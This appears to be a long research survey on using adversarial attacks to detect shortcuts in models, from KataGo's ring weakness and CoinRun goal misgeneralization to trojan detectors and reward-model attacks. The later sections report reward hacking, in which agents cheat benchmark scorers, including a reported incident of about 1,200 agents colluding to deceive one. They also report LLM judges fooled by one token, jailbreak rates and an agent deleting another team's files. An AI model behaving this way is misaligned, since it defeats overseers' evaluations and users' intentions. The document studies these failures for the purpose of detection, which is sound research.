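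"Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression" studies transformers that solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. A one-layer linear transformer can do this by taking one step of gradient descent. The paper proves that an attacker can force such a model to give any answer by changing a single example, and derives a formula for the change. The formula worked on trained one-layer transformers. On GPT-2-style transformers it caused large errors but did not produce the intended answers, so these models do not solve the task with just one step of gradient descent.

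The comparison with least squares was less clear. The transformers' predictions diverged from those of least squares as the attack's target moved further from the true answer. The gap was much larger on prompts designed to attack a transformer than on prompts designed to attack least squares, where some of the transformers still gave predictions similar to those of least squares. The transformers may therefore share some of the weaknesses of least squares and have others of their own.

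These results show that the transformers do not compute least squares on every possible prompt. They may still compute something close to least squares on ordinary prompts but not on strange ones. Anwar and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the models use different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

Transfer between transformers raises the same difficulty. Attacks transferred well between small models that differed only in their random initialization, but less well as the models grew. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models with the same design and training may learn different algorithms. Stevinson and colleagues showed that the arrangement of features alone can determine whether an attack transfers, so the models could also have learned the same algorithm and stored it differently. A failed transfer therefore shows that two models differ, but not whether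 they learned different algorithms.

Least squares is easy to attack. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the y values in the prompt, so changing one of them by enough can usually move the prediction anywhere. A transformer that had learned least squares perfectly would have the same weakness without relying on any shortcut. When Anwar and colleagues trained transformers on attacked prompts, the models became much harder to mislead, so they must have learned something other than least squares. In some cases they lost little accuracy on ordinary prompts.

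## Adversarial search for misgeneralization in agents

The attacks described so far change an input that a model receives once. An agent, such as a program that plays a game or controls a robot, takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it observes next. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. An attacker may be able to choose an opponent's moves or the whole environment, but usually cannot edit the agent's observations pixel by pixel.

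In a game, the rules replace the perturbation budget, because the attacker may take any action open to a legal player. Failure is also harder to define than in image classification, where a faint change to a picture of a panda leaves the correct label unchanged. An agent that loses a game may simply have faced a better player, so researchers need some evidence that the opponent won by exploiting a particular weakness.

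### Opponents that win by being seen

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against versions of each other. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, the "victim", and trained a new blocker against it. This turns the contest into a learning problem for one agent. If T gives the next state of the game from the current state s and both players' actions, the attacker faces

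T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

where a_α is the attacker's action and π_v is the victim's fixed policy, the rule that gives the probability of each of its actions. The attacker can observe what the victim does but not its weights, and learns whatever behaviour wins most often.

The new blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground and wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim.

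To find out why the attack works, the researchers masked the victim runner's view of the blocker, replacing the blocker's real position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games. Masking made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games.

The adversary could physically block the runner just as easily in both conditions, so masking separates the effect of seeing the adversary from the effect of touching it. Nearly all of the adversary's success depends on the runner seeing it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

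The test identifies the input the attack works through, but not the rule the runner applies to it. The results against the normal blocker show that the blocker's position is useful information, so the runner was not wrong to use it. Training the runner further against both blockers cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%, but raised the normal blocker's wins from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have used features that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate, like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Alternatively, the runner might have learned sensible responses to standing opponents but nothing in particular about opponents lying on the floor. A new adversary trained against the further-trained runner won at least as often as the first, but by tripping it.

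### A beginner's strategy that beats KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so their failures might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a far stronger agent, KataGo, the best publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A group that the opponent cannot capture is alive.

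KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo learned by self-play, but the adversary trained on games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose its opponent's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions with more search.

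The first adversary beat KataGo without search 99.9% of the time by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a fixed rule against such passes, and this adversary then lost every game. They repeated the attack on the protected program and got a different adversary, at about 14% of the computing cost of training KataGo. Its results against KataGo without the added rule were:

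| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, and it ranked at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It still beats KataGo, which indicates that its wins come from a weakness in KataGo.

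The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

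People can learn the strategy. The team's expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

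The adversary transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But it was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies, and luring an opponent into building a ring depends on that opponent's habits. David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave ring positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, and reports in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that all three misjudged them badly. Programs can therefore share a weakness even when an attack trained on one rarely beats the others.

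### A wrong rule for when a group is alive

Wu's explanation is that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board received information only from nearby points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbour and pass the sum to the next.

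Suppose a Go group has two liberties, and a running count of them passes from one stone to the next at each step. If the stones form a line, the count stops at the last stone with a total of 2. If 12 stones form a ring, the count never reaches an end. After 36 steps it has gone round three times and counted each liberty three times, giving a total of 6, so a group in serious danger appears safe.

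Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He adds in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the group often survives even then, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

The best evidence that KataGo learned a wrong rule about rings comes from small edits to the board. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one or two stones to break a ring, while keeping the best moves, the safety of every group and the player in the lead the same. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. The ring attack therefore meets the conditions for an informative attack. The evidence also doesn't come only from a search for weak points. In another thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls that the problem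 with rings was first noticed around 2020 or 2021, before anyone had trained the adversary.

A rival explanation is that KataGo doesn't look far enough ahead, and more search does help. In ten positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary also adapts to search. In its wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after when KataGo used 10 million.

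Limited search explains why the complete program doesn't correct the error, but not why the error occurs with rings. The edited boards require equally long lines of play with and without the ring, yet the network evaluates them differently before any search begins. The network also guides which moves the search explores, so if it rates a ring as safe, the search will put little effort into moves that could save the ring.

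A shortage of data is compatible with KataGo having learned a shortcut. A rule that works only on groups without large rings would survive training because such rings are rare, just as the location rule survived in the star-and-moon network. If KataGo's network does apply such a rule, its judgement is a shortcut in the sense used here.

Nobody has found the counting method inside KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues located a few channels in its 26th layer whose activity changes across the whole board when a ring is broken, which shows where the difference appears but not what the network calculates. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some puzzles, a chess network's middle layers found the right move, but learned preferences for safe play overrode it in the final output. Steering the network away from those preferences recovered most of the lost solutions. KataGo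 might likewise compute the right move for rings and then override it, and only an examination of its internal calculations could rule this out.

### Defences, and KataGo in 2026

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games began from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each.

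| Defence | New attack | Attack's wins | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same network | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, by the final adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
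| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits, and a 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is well below the original attack's. But no defence stopped every new adversary, and the new adversaries needed much less computation than the programs they beat.

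The new ring attacks differ from the old ones mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against each version about equally easily. The retrained programs, however, beat the old attacks and lost to the new ones. They seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule, much as Jia and Liang's retrained reading system learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

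In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating positions. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because the network receives the forbidden moves as input. The attack succeeds more often than most of the ring attacks in the table, but it suggests no comparable rule that KataGo might be following.

In the discussion of *Beyond the board*, one commenter suggested that the newer attacks work by delaying the disaster past the point the network can predict. Wu replied that two of them, including the one on the transformer, are still ring attacks.

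The transformer result corrects part of Wu's account by showing that the weakness does not require a convolutional network, since a transformer isn't limited to passing information between nearby points. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But self-play looks unnecessary too. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 of the original adversary's games, they measured a 70.4% probability of a successful attack on a purely convolutional network. Large rings are also rare in human games, so rarity remains the most plausible common cause.

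Mixing transformer layers with convolutional ones reduced that probability to 23.9%, but Ju and colleagues measured this on games played against KataGo. An adversary trained against the mixed network might do better, as happened with every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried.

KataGo now has a transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the network misreads complicated fights less often, but it doesn't mention rings. Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so KataGo's current resistance to such attacks is unknown.

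In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The result provides little evidence about ring attacks. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, which put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. That game was a contest over territory, with no fierce fight in the middle.

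### The agent that ran past the coin

KataGo still plays to win, which is the right goal, but it loses because it misjudges a group of stones. An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward in every training level, however many levels there are.

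*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had the skill to reach the coin, unlike an agent that fails because it falls into a pit on the way.

Ignoring the coin is a shortcut in the strict sense, because the researchers chose in advance which correlation to break. It is also easy to prevent once someone has thought of it. Agents ignored the coin less often when its position varied more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the level.

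### Choosing training levels by regret

In a more complicated environment, designers may not know which correlation to break. They can instead have an adversary look for training levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses this approach. Let V(π, ℓ) be the average reward that policy π earns in level ℓ. The policy's regret is the reward it misses by not acting as well as possible there:

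Regret(π, ℓ) = max over π′ of V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over randomly drawn levels. The minimax regret objective is

min over π of [ max over ℓ of Regret(π, ℓ) ]

so the adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to reduce it.

Suppose the coin is worth 10 and lies away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in those levels, earns 9.99 on average. The best possible average is 10, so correcting the agent would barely raise its average reward, and ordinary training may stop before that happens. But the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible reward and its own, is 10 in every level where the coin has moved. An adversary that searches for high regret will keep presenting such levels until the agent goes for the coin.

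Searching for levels in which the agent earns the least works less well than searching for levels with high regret, because the adversary could choose a level in which a wall makes the coin unreachable. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent learns nothing about coins. The regret is also 0, so an adversary searching for high regret has no reason to choose that level.

The paper proves that training that comes close to the highest average reward can still produce goal misgeneralization, but training that comes close to minimax regret cannot. In the example, a policy that always goes skilfully for the coin has no regret in any level. If training ends within 0.1 of that optimum, the agent misses at most 0.1 of reward in every level, including those with a moved coin. The agent that ignores the coin misses 10 in those levels, so this training cannot produce it.

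The experiments used small grid worlds, including a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned to pursue the wrong goal when levels that could distinguish it from the intended goal were rare. Existing methods that select levels by estimated regret were more robust, but did not always find a minimax regret policy.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that practical training may not meet. First, the possible levels must include some where the two goals call for different behavior. If the level generator can only put the coin at the end, both policies have zero regret everywhere and no adversary can tell them apart. Second, the adversary must find these levels, and a failed search is only weak evidence that there are none.

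Estimating regret is also difficult, because it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. One estimate that takes little compute uses the highest reward the agent has earned in a level so far. If the agent has never touched the moved coin, that reward is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0 and the method discards a level that would reveal the misgeneralization. A separately trained agent or a planning program can give a better estimate if it can solve the level.

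The reward must also match what the designers want in the new levels. If they had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level when they wanted it to get the coin, running past the coin would produce no regret. High regret alone does not show that the agent has the wrong goal. An agent that heads for the coin but dies at the first obstacle also has a regret of 10, so someone still has to check what the agent was doing when it failed.

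## Building and validating a detector based on attack success

A search for failures becomes a detector when its procedure is fixed in advance. The detector attacks the model in a specified way, computes a score, and reports a probable shortcut if the score passes a threshold. The more often the procedure flags models that have no shortcut, the weaker the evidence such a report provides.

### Specifying the test

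Take the pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals from marks such as a metal token. A hospital that wants to check a new classifier for this fault has to settle four things:

- What the attack may change. Here it could paste, move or remove marks near the edge of the scan while leaving the lungs alone. Faint noise over the whole scan would test for something else.
- The budget. This covers the effort of the search (steps, restarts, queries to the model) as well as the size of the change. Two laboratories that use the same ε but different numbers of steps are running different tests.
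- The score. The share of scans on which an attack succeeds is often close to 100% for every model. The size of the smallest successful change varies more.
- The control models. These should match the classifier in everything except that the marks in their training scans have nothing to do with pneumonia. There should be several, because networks that differ only in their random starting point can differ in vulnerability.

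If d is the median size of the smallest successful change, a simple score is

s = log( d_controls / d_model )

A score of 0 means that the classifier is as hard to attack as the controls, and a score of log 2 means that attacking it takes half as large a change as attacking the controls. The spread of scores among the controls shows where to put the threshold. Causes of vulnerability that the classifier shares with its controls, such as interference between features or high-dimensional geometry, largely cancel out.

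The changes an attack is allowed to make can determine whether s is positive or negative. For the networks that learned Moayeri and colleagues' colour cue, s would have been negative under small pixel changes, because the cue made these networks harder to attack. If the attack had been allowed to swap the colours, s would probably have been positive.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, and that a test flags 90% of them. The table compares two false-alarm rates.

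| | Flags 80% of sound models | Flags 10% of sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut models flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Sound models flagged | 560 | 70 |
| Chance of a shortcut after a warning | 33% | 79% |
| Chance of a shortcut after no warning | 18% | 4.5% |

If a detector flags 90% of models that have learned a shortcut and 80% of those that haven't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A warning then raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to only 33%, which hardly justifies running the attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10% raises the ratio to 9, even if the detector finds no more shortcuts.

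Even the better test raises mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, the test flags 45 of them and 95 sound models, so 32% of the flagged models rely on one.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes more control models than most experiments have. If the test flags none of 20 sound controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be 14%, since a test with that rate would pass all 20 about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 10% with the same confidence takes 29 controls without a false alarm, and these must be separate from the controls used to set the threshold.

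### Planting a flaw to know the answer

Nobody knows which column of the two-by-two table most real networks belong in, so nobody can count a detector's hits and false alarms. Researchers get around this by planting the flaw themselves, usually a trojan (or backdoor), which makes the network produce a particular wrong output when the input contains a particular trigger.

Backdoor detection is the most developed case of a detector built on attacks. A well-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a trojan creates an unusually easy route into its target class. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize the average over many pictures x of

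L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p ), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask sets how much of each pixel to replace, and the pattern sets what to replace it with. The first term pushes every picture into class t, while the second keeps the mask small. This produces a trigger for every class, even in a clean network, so the method then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest. It takes the distance between each mask's size and the median size over all classes, and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. It flags a class as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and the result is above 2.

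For example, suppose nine classes need masks of 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The first class scores 80/14.8, or about 5.4, so the method flags it, while the second scores only about 1.3.

The method uses the other classes of the same network as controls, which neatly accounts for the fact that all networks are vulnerable. But the comparison fails when too many classes have trojans. If five of the nine classes had trojans with 20-pixel triggers, the median would be 20 and none of the five would stand out. This is a serious limitation for finding shortcuts, because a dataset can easily contain a cue for every class, as Yu and colleagues' planted patterns did. A large trigger may also need as big a mask as a clean class does. The search may miss a trigger that works only on pictures of one source class, because it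 doesn't help to move pictures of all the other classes. A clean class can also raise a false alarm if a small natural object is enough to make the network predict that class.

A successor called TABOR adds further penalties on the size and form of the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that TABOR's creators recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

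### Benchmarks with triggers that people can name

In a harder test, Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using triggers that a layperson would recognize, and asked how well various tools help people discover the trojans.

| Trigger | Example | How often the trojans work |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0 to 98.0% |
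| A style applied to the whole picture | Wood grain makes a ladle a "capuchin" | 82.0 to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8 to 42.8% |

They tried to make the network learn the intended trigger. For the patches, they poisoned one picture in 3,000, varied the colours, and blurred the patch's border so that the network could not simply learn to react to sharp edges. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one source class. To teach the network this restriction, they added the same trigger to pictures of other classes without changing their labels.

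The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for a model's decision. They gave these methods pictures that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the heatmap matched the patch's position. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

The seven feature-synthesis methods had a harder task, because they had to construct the trigger without being given an example of it. They did better, though Casper and colleagues still find much room for improvement. Making adversarial patches with an image generator helped most on average across the 12 trojans. The same method had earlier led to the discovery that adding a traffic light to an image of a bee can make a network classify it as a fly. Casper and colleagues scored each method by how much its pictures helped people identify the trigger, so a method gets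 no credit for a trigger that fools the network but that nobody can identify. This suits diagnosis better than counting successful attacks would.

The comparison gave TABOR a slight advantage. TABOR normally searches for a trigger in one part of the picture, so for the style trojans the researchers let it change the whole picture. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network would not know which setting to use.

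*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reused the 12 trojans and added four whose triggers the organizers kept secret. After the competition, they revealed that a spoon triggered the label "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". These four triggers worked on only 17.6 to 40.0% of pictures. Secret triggers are a better test than published ones because nobody can tune a method to produce a known answer. The entries set a new record on the original benchmark, but helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult. The organizers describe trojan discovery as a "basic sanity check".

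That modesty is justified, because a trojan tends to be an especially strong association, and a method that finds trojans may miss weaker ones. The network also doesn't need the trojan to classify ordinary pictures. Implanting all 12 lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the network presumably still recognized bullfrogs about as well as before. A shortcut, by contrast, produces many of a network's correct answers. Success on these benchmarks therefore shows that a tool can find what a network is sensitive to, but testing whether it can find what the network relies on takes a different kind of planted flaw.

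### Varying the strength of the shortcut

One such design plants a cue that helps during training and varies how often it appears. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* did this by putting a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures used to fine-tune a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. In such a picture, Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, because the square wasn't there, so the search for a cue should not be limited to ordinary test pictures.

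Their own method analyzes the training pictures instead. It finds the ones whose effect on the network's parameters is most similar to that of the test picture, then identifies which of their pixels account for the similarity. In this case, it identified the red square. When the researchers raised the share of patched training pictures, the method gave the patch's pixels more weight.

An attack could also find the square patch by adding it to an image of a cow. To validate an attack-based detector, researchers would train several networks at each prevalence of the patch and check that the detector's score rises with the accuracy the networks lose when the patch is removed. A detector tested only at 0% and 100% prevalence might miss every network that relies moderately on a cue.

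A red square is an easy target, however. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, work with natural cues that people may not be able to see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. Their method, OSCAR, tests a hypothesis about a whole dataset by comparing three networks:

- the test model, which may have learned the shortcut
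- a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels
- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every test image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network according to an attribution method, and takes the median rank of each region over all the images. This gives one profile per network. If the test model uses the attribute, its profile should resemble the attribute model's by more than their common resemblance to the baseline would explain. The partial correlation measures this. With r for the ordinary correlation between two profiles, and T, A and B for the test, attribute and baseline models, it is

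( r_TA − r_TB · r_AB ) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²) )

Suppose the test and attribute models correlate with each other at 0.72. If they correlate with the baseline at 0.9 and 0.8, their partial correlation is zero. In that case, all three networks may simply rely on the middle of the picture. If their correlations with the baseline are 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the partial correlation is about 0.66.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three pairs of attributes: hair colour with gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. The most skewed face data contained 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. Partial correlations for models trained on the skewed data ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets. For the photographs and X-rays, the researchers then increased each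 smaller group in steps to 2,000 images, where 2,500 would be perfect balance. Accuracy rose for the group with the lowest accuracy, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

They also checked a sign that is easier to measure, whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from the network's internal features. The classifier can do this almost as well in networks that don't depend on the attribute as in those that do. For a ResNet50 on the X-rays, it scored 0.924 after skewed training and 0.909 after balanced training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like adversarial vulnerability, a readable attribute is present in nearly every network, whatever the network relies on, and is informative only when compared with a suitable control.

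OSCAR requires someone to suspect the attribute and label it in every training image. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but attribution maps are smooth, so neighbouring regions get similar ranks and the test underestimates how often agreement arises by chance. The evidence is also correlational, since two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons. Attacking only the regions OSCAR picks out, in both the test model and the baseline, would supply the missing intervention. Attack studies would in turn benefit from OSCAR's balanced baseline, a control that most of them lack.

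### Attacking reward models

Developers train many language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to favor long or confident answers, the language model will learn to write them. An attacker can look for such faults before the language model learns to exploit them, by searching for answers that the reward model overrates.

Attacks on reward models have no natural perturbation budget, because the attacker may write anything as long as the answer is bad. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. It learns to write poor answers that are unlike the target's training data but still get a high score from the target. The method found such answers for several strong reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers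 to the training data made the reward models harder to exploit.

Some attacks are much simpler. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied language models used to judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. The judges often accepted a single punctuation mark, or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no solution after it. Because a person can describe this trick and it works on many questions, it reveals more about the judge's strategy than an unreadable string would.

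Answers that a reward model overrates are, on their own, weak evidence of a shortcut, because any imperfect scorer overrates some answers and a search will find them. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed around 0, with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Among answers that score 3, the average quality is 2.4 and the average error is 0.6. Searching for high scores has selected for error, even though the errors follow no rule. With a shortcut, the same feature would raise the scores of many bad answers.

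Automatic searches also need a proxy for quality. The obvious candidate is a second reward model, so that the search can flag answers on which the two models disagree. This works for faults found in only one of them. But if both learned from preference data in which people favoured longer answers, both will overrate length, and the search will miss this. Researchers can also start from the data. *UNMASK*, for example, linked apologetic refusals to preference labels. An attacker could test whether a given reward model has learned that link by adding or removing the apology while keeping the substance of the answer.

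Agents sometimes run this kind of search without being asked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### When the attack fails

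A detector may find nothing because it searched too little. Andy Zou of the security company Gray Swan argued in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025) that fixed sets of attacks, which don't adapt to the model, create a false sense of security. In a public competition with adaptive attackers, every agent eventually broke its rules, on average about once in 25 chats. If each chat independently had that chance, an evaluator who stopped after 20 would see no violation 44% of the time. In more recent competition figures on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke a model, so the other 74% could each have reported that their attacks had failed.

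Putting more effort into an attack doesn't help if the attack cannot make the change that would expose the unintended solution. For example, a classifier may recognize ships by the water around them. Faint noise cannot replace the water, so this shortcut can survive every attack within the budget. Similarly, KataGo would not have lost to the ring strategy if its opponents had been allowed to play only ordinary games.

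Gradient masking is harder to notice because the search appears to run normally. It may have affected the VOne models, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. Dapello and colleagues reported in 2020 that this stage made networks more robust to attack. In their comparison of robustness with human-like vision, Hoak and colleagues had to exclude all seven VOne models because AutoAttack could not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated the models' robustness.

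That doesn't show that VOne models are vulnerable, so their entry should be "no result", which a detector needs as a third outcome besides "flagged" and "clear". Recording them as robust would have added seven biologically inspired models to the robust end of the comparison, and might have made robustness appear linked to resemblance to the brain.

Some checks can expose a masked gradient. Neither a gradient-free attack nor one transferred from another model should succeed where a gradient attack fails. Accuracy should fall to chance or below when the budget is large enough for the attack to replace the whole image. If the model adds random noise, as the VOne stage does, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

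Before trusting a failed attack, researchers can check for all three problems at once by planting a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the model and running the same attack on it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of containing a shortcut, and the attack finds 60% of planted shortcuts and flags 10% of sound models. A failed attack then lowers the probability of a shortcut to 16%. If the attack finds only 10% of planted shortcuts and still flags 10% of sound models, a failed attack leaves the probability at 30%.

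### Attack success and cheating in the same models

A natural question about current language models is whether the ones that are easy to attack also cheat. Cheating, or reward hacking, means satisfying the scorer without doing the work, which is close to an agent's version of an unintended solution. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures both vulnerability and cheating. Its misuse tests measure the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and its cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

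| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every column, as the diagnostic would predict. But three models would fall into the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance, and the two safeguard tests are too similar to count separately. The pattern seems to reverse for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest against this attack, although the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

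Gray Swan publishes these rates side by side, but nobody seems to have published a correlation between them. With the 20 models in the cheating test, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.45 to be significant, and higher in practice because models from the same developer resemble each other. A developer that spends heavily on safety may also lower both rates by separate means, which would produce a correlation even if a model's vulnerability to attack had nothing to do with how it does its tasks.

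The two rates also measure different things. A jailbreak gets a model to give help its developer wanted it to refuse, so its success is a sign of weak safeguards. An agent that deletes another team's files to free up disk space has misread or ignored what its users wanted, without any attacker involved. A closer test would target the agent's conduct on the task itself, for example by adding a loophole to the scorer and measuring how obvious the loophole must be before the agent exploits it. Comparing checkpoints of one model, trained with and without exploitable scorers, would remove the differences between developers.
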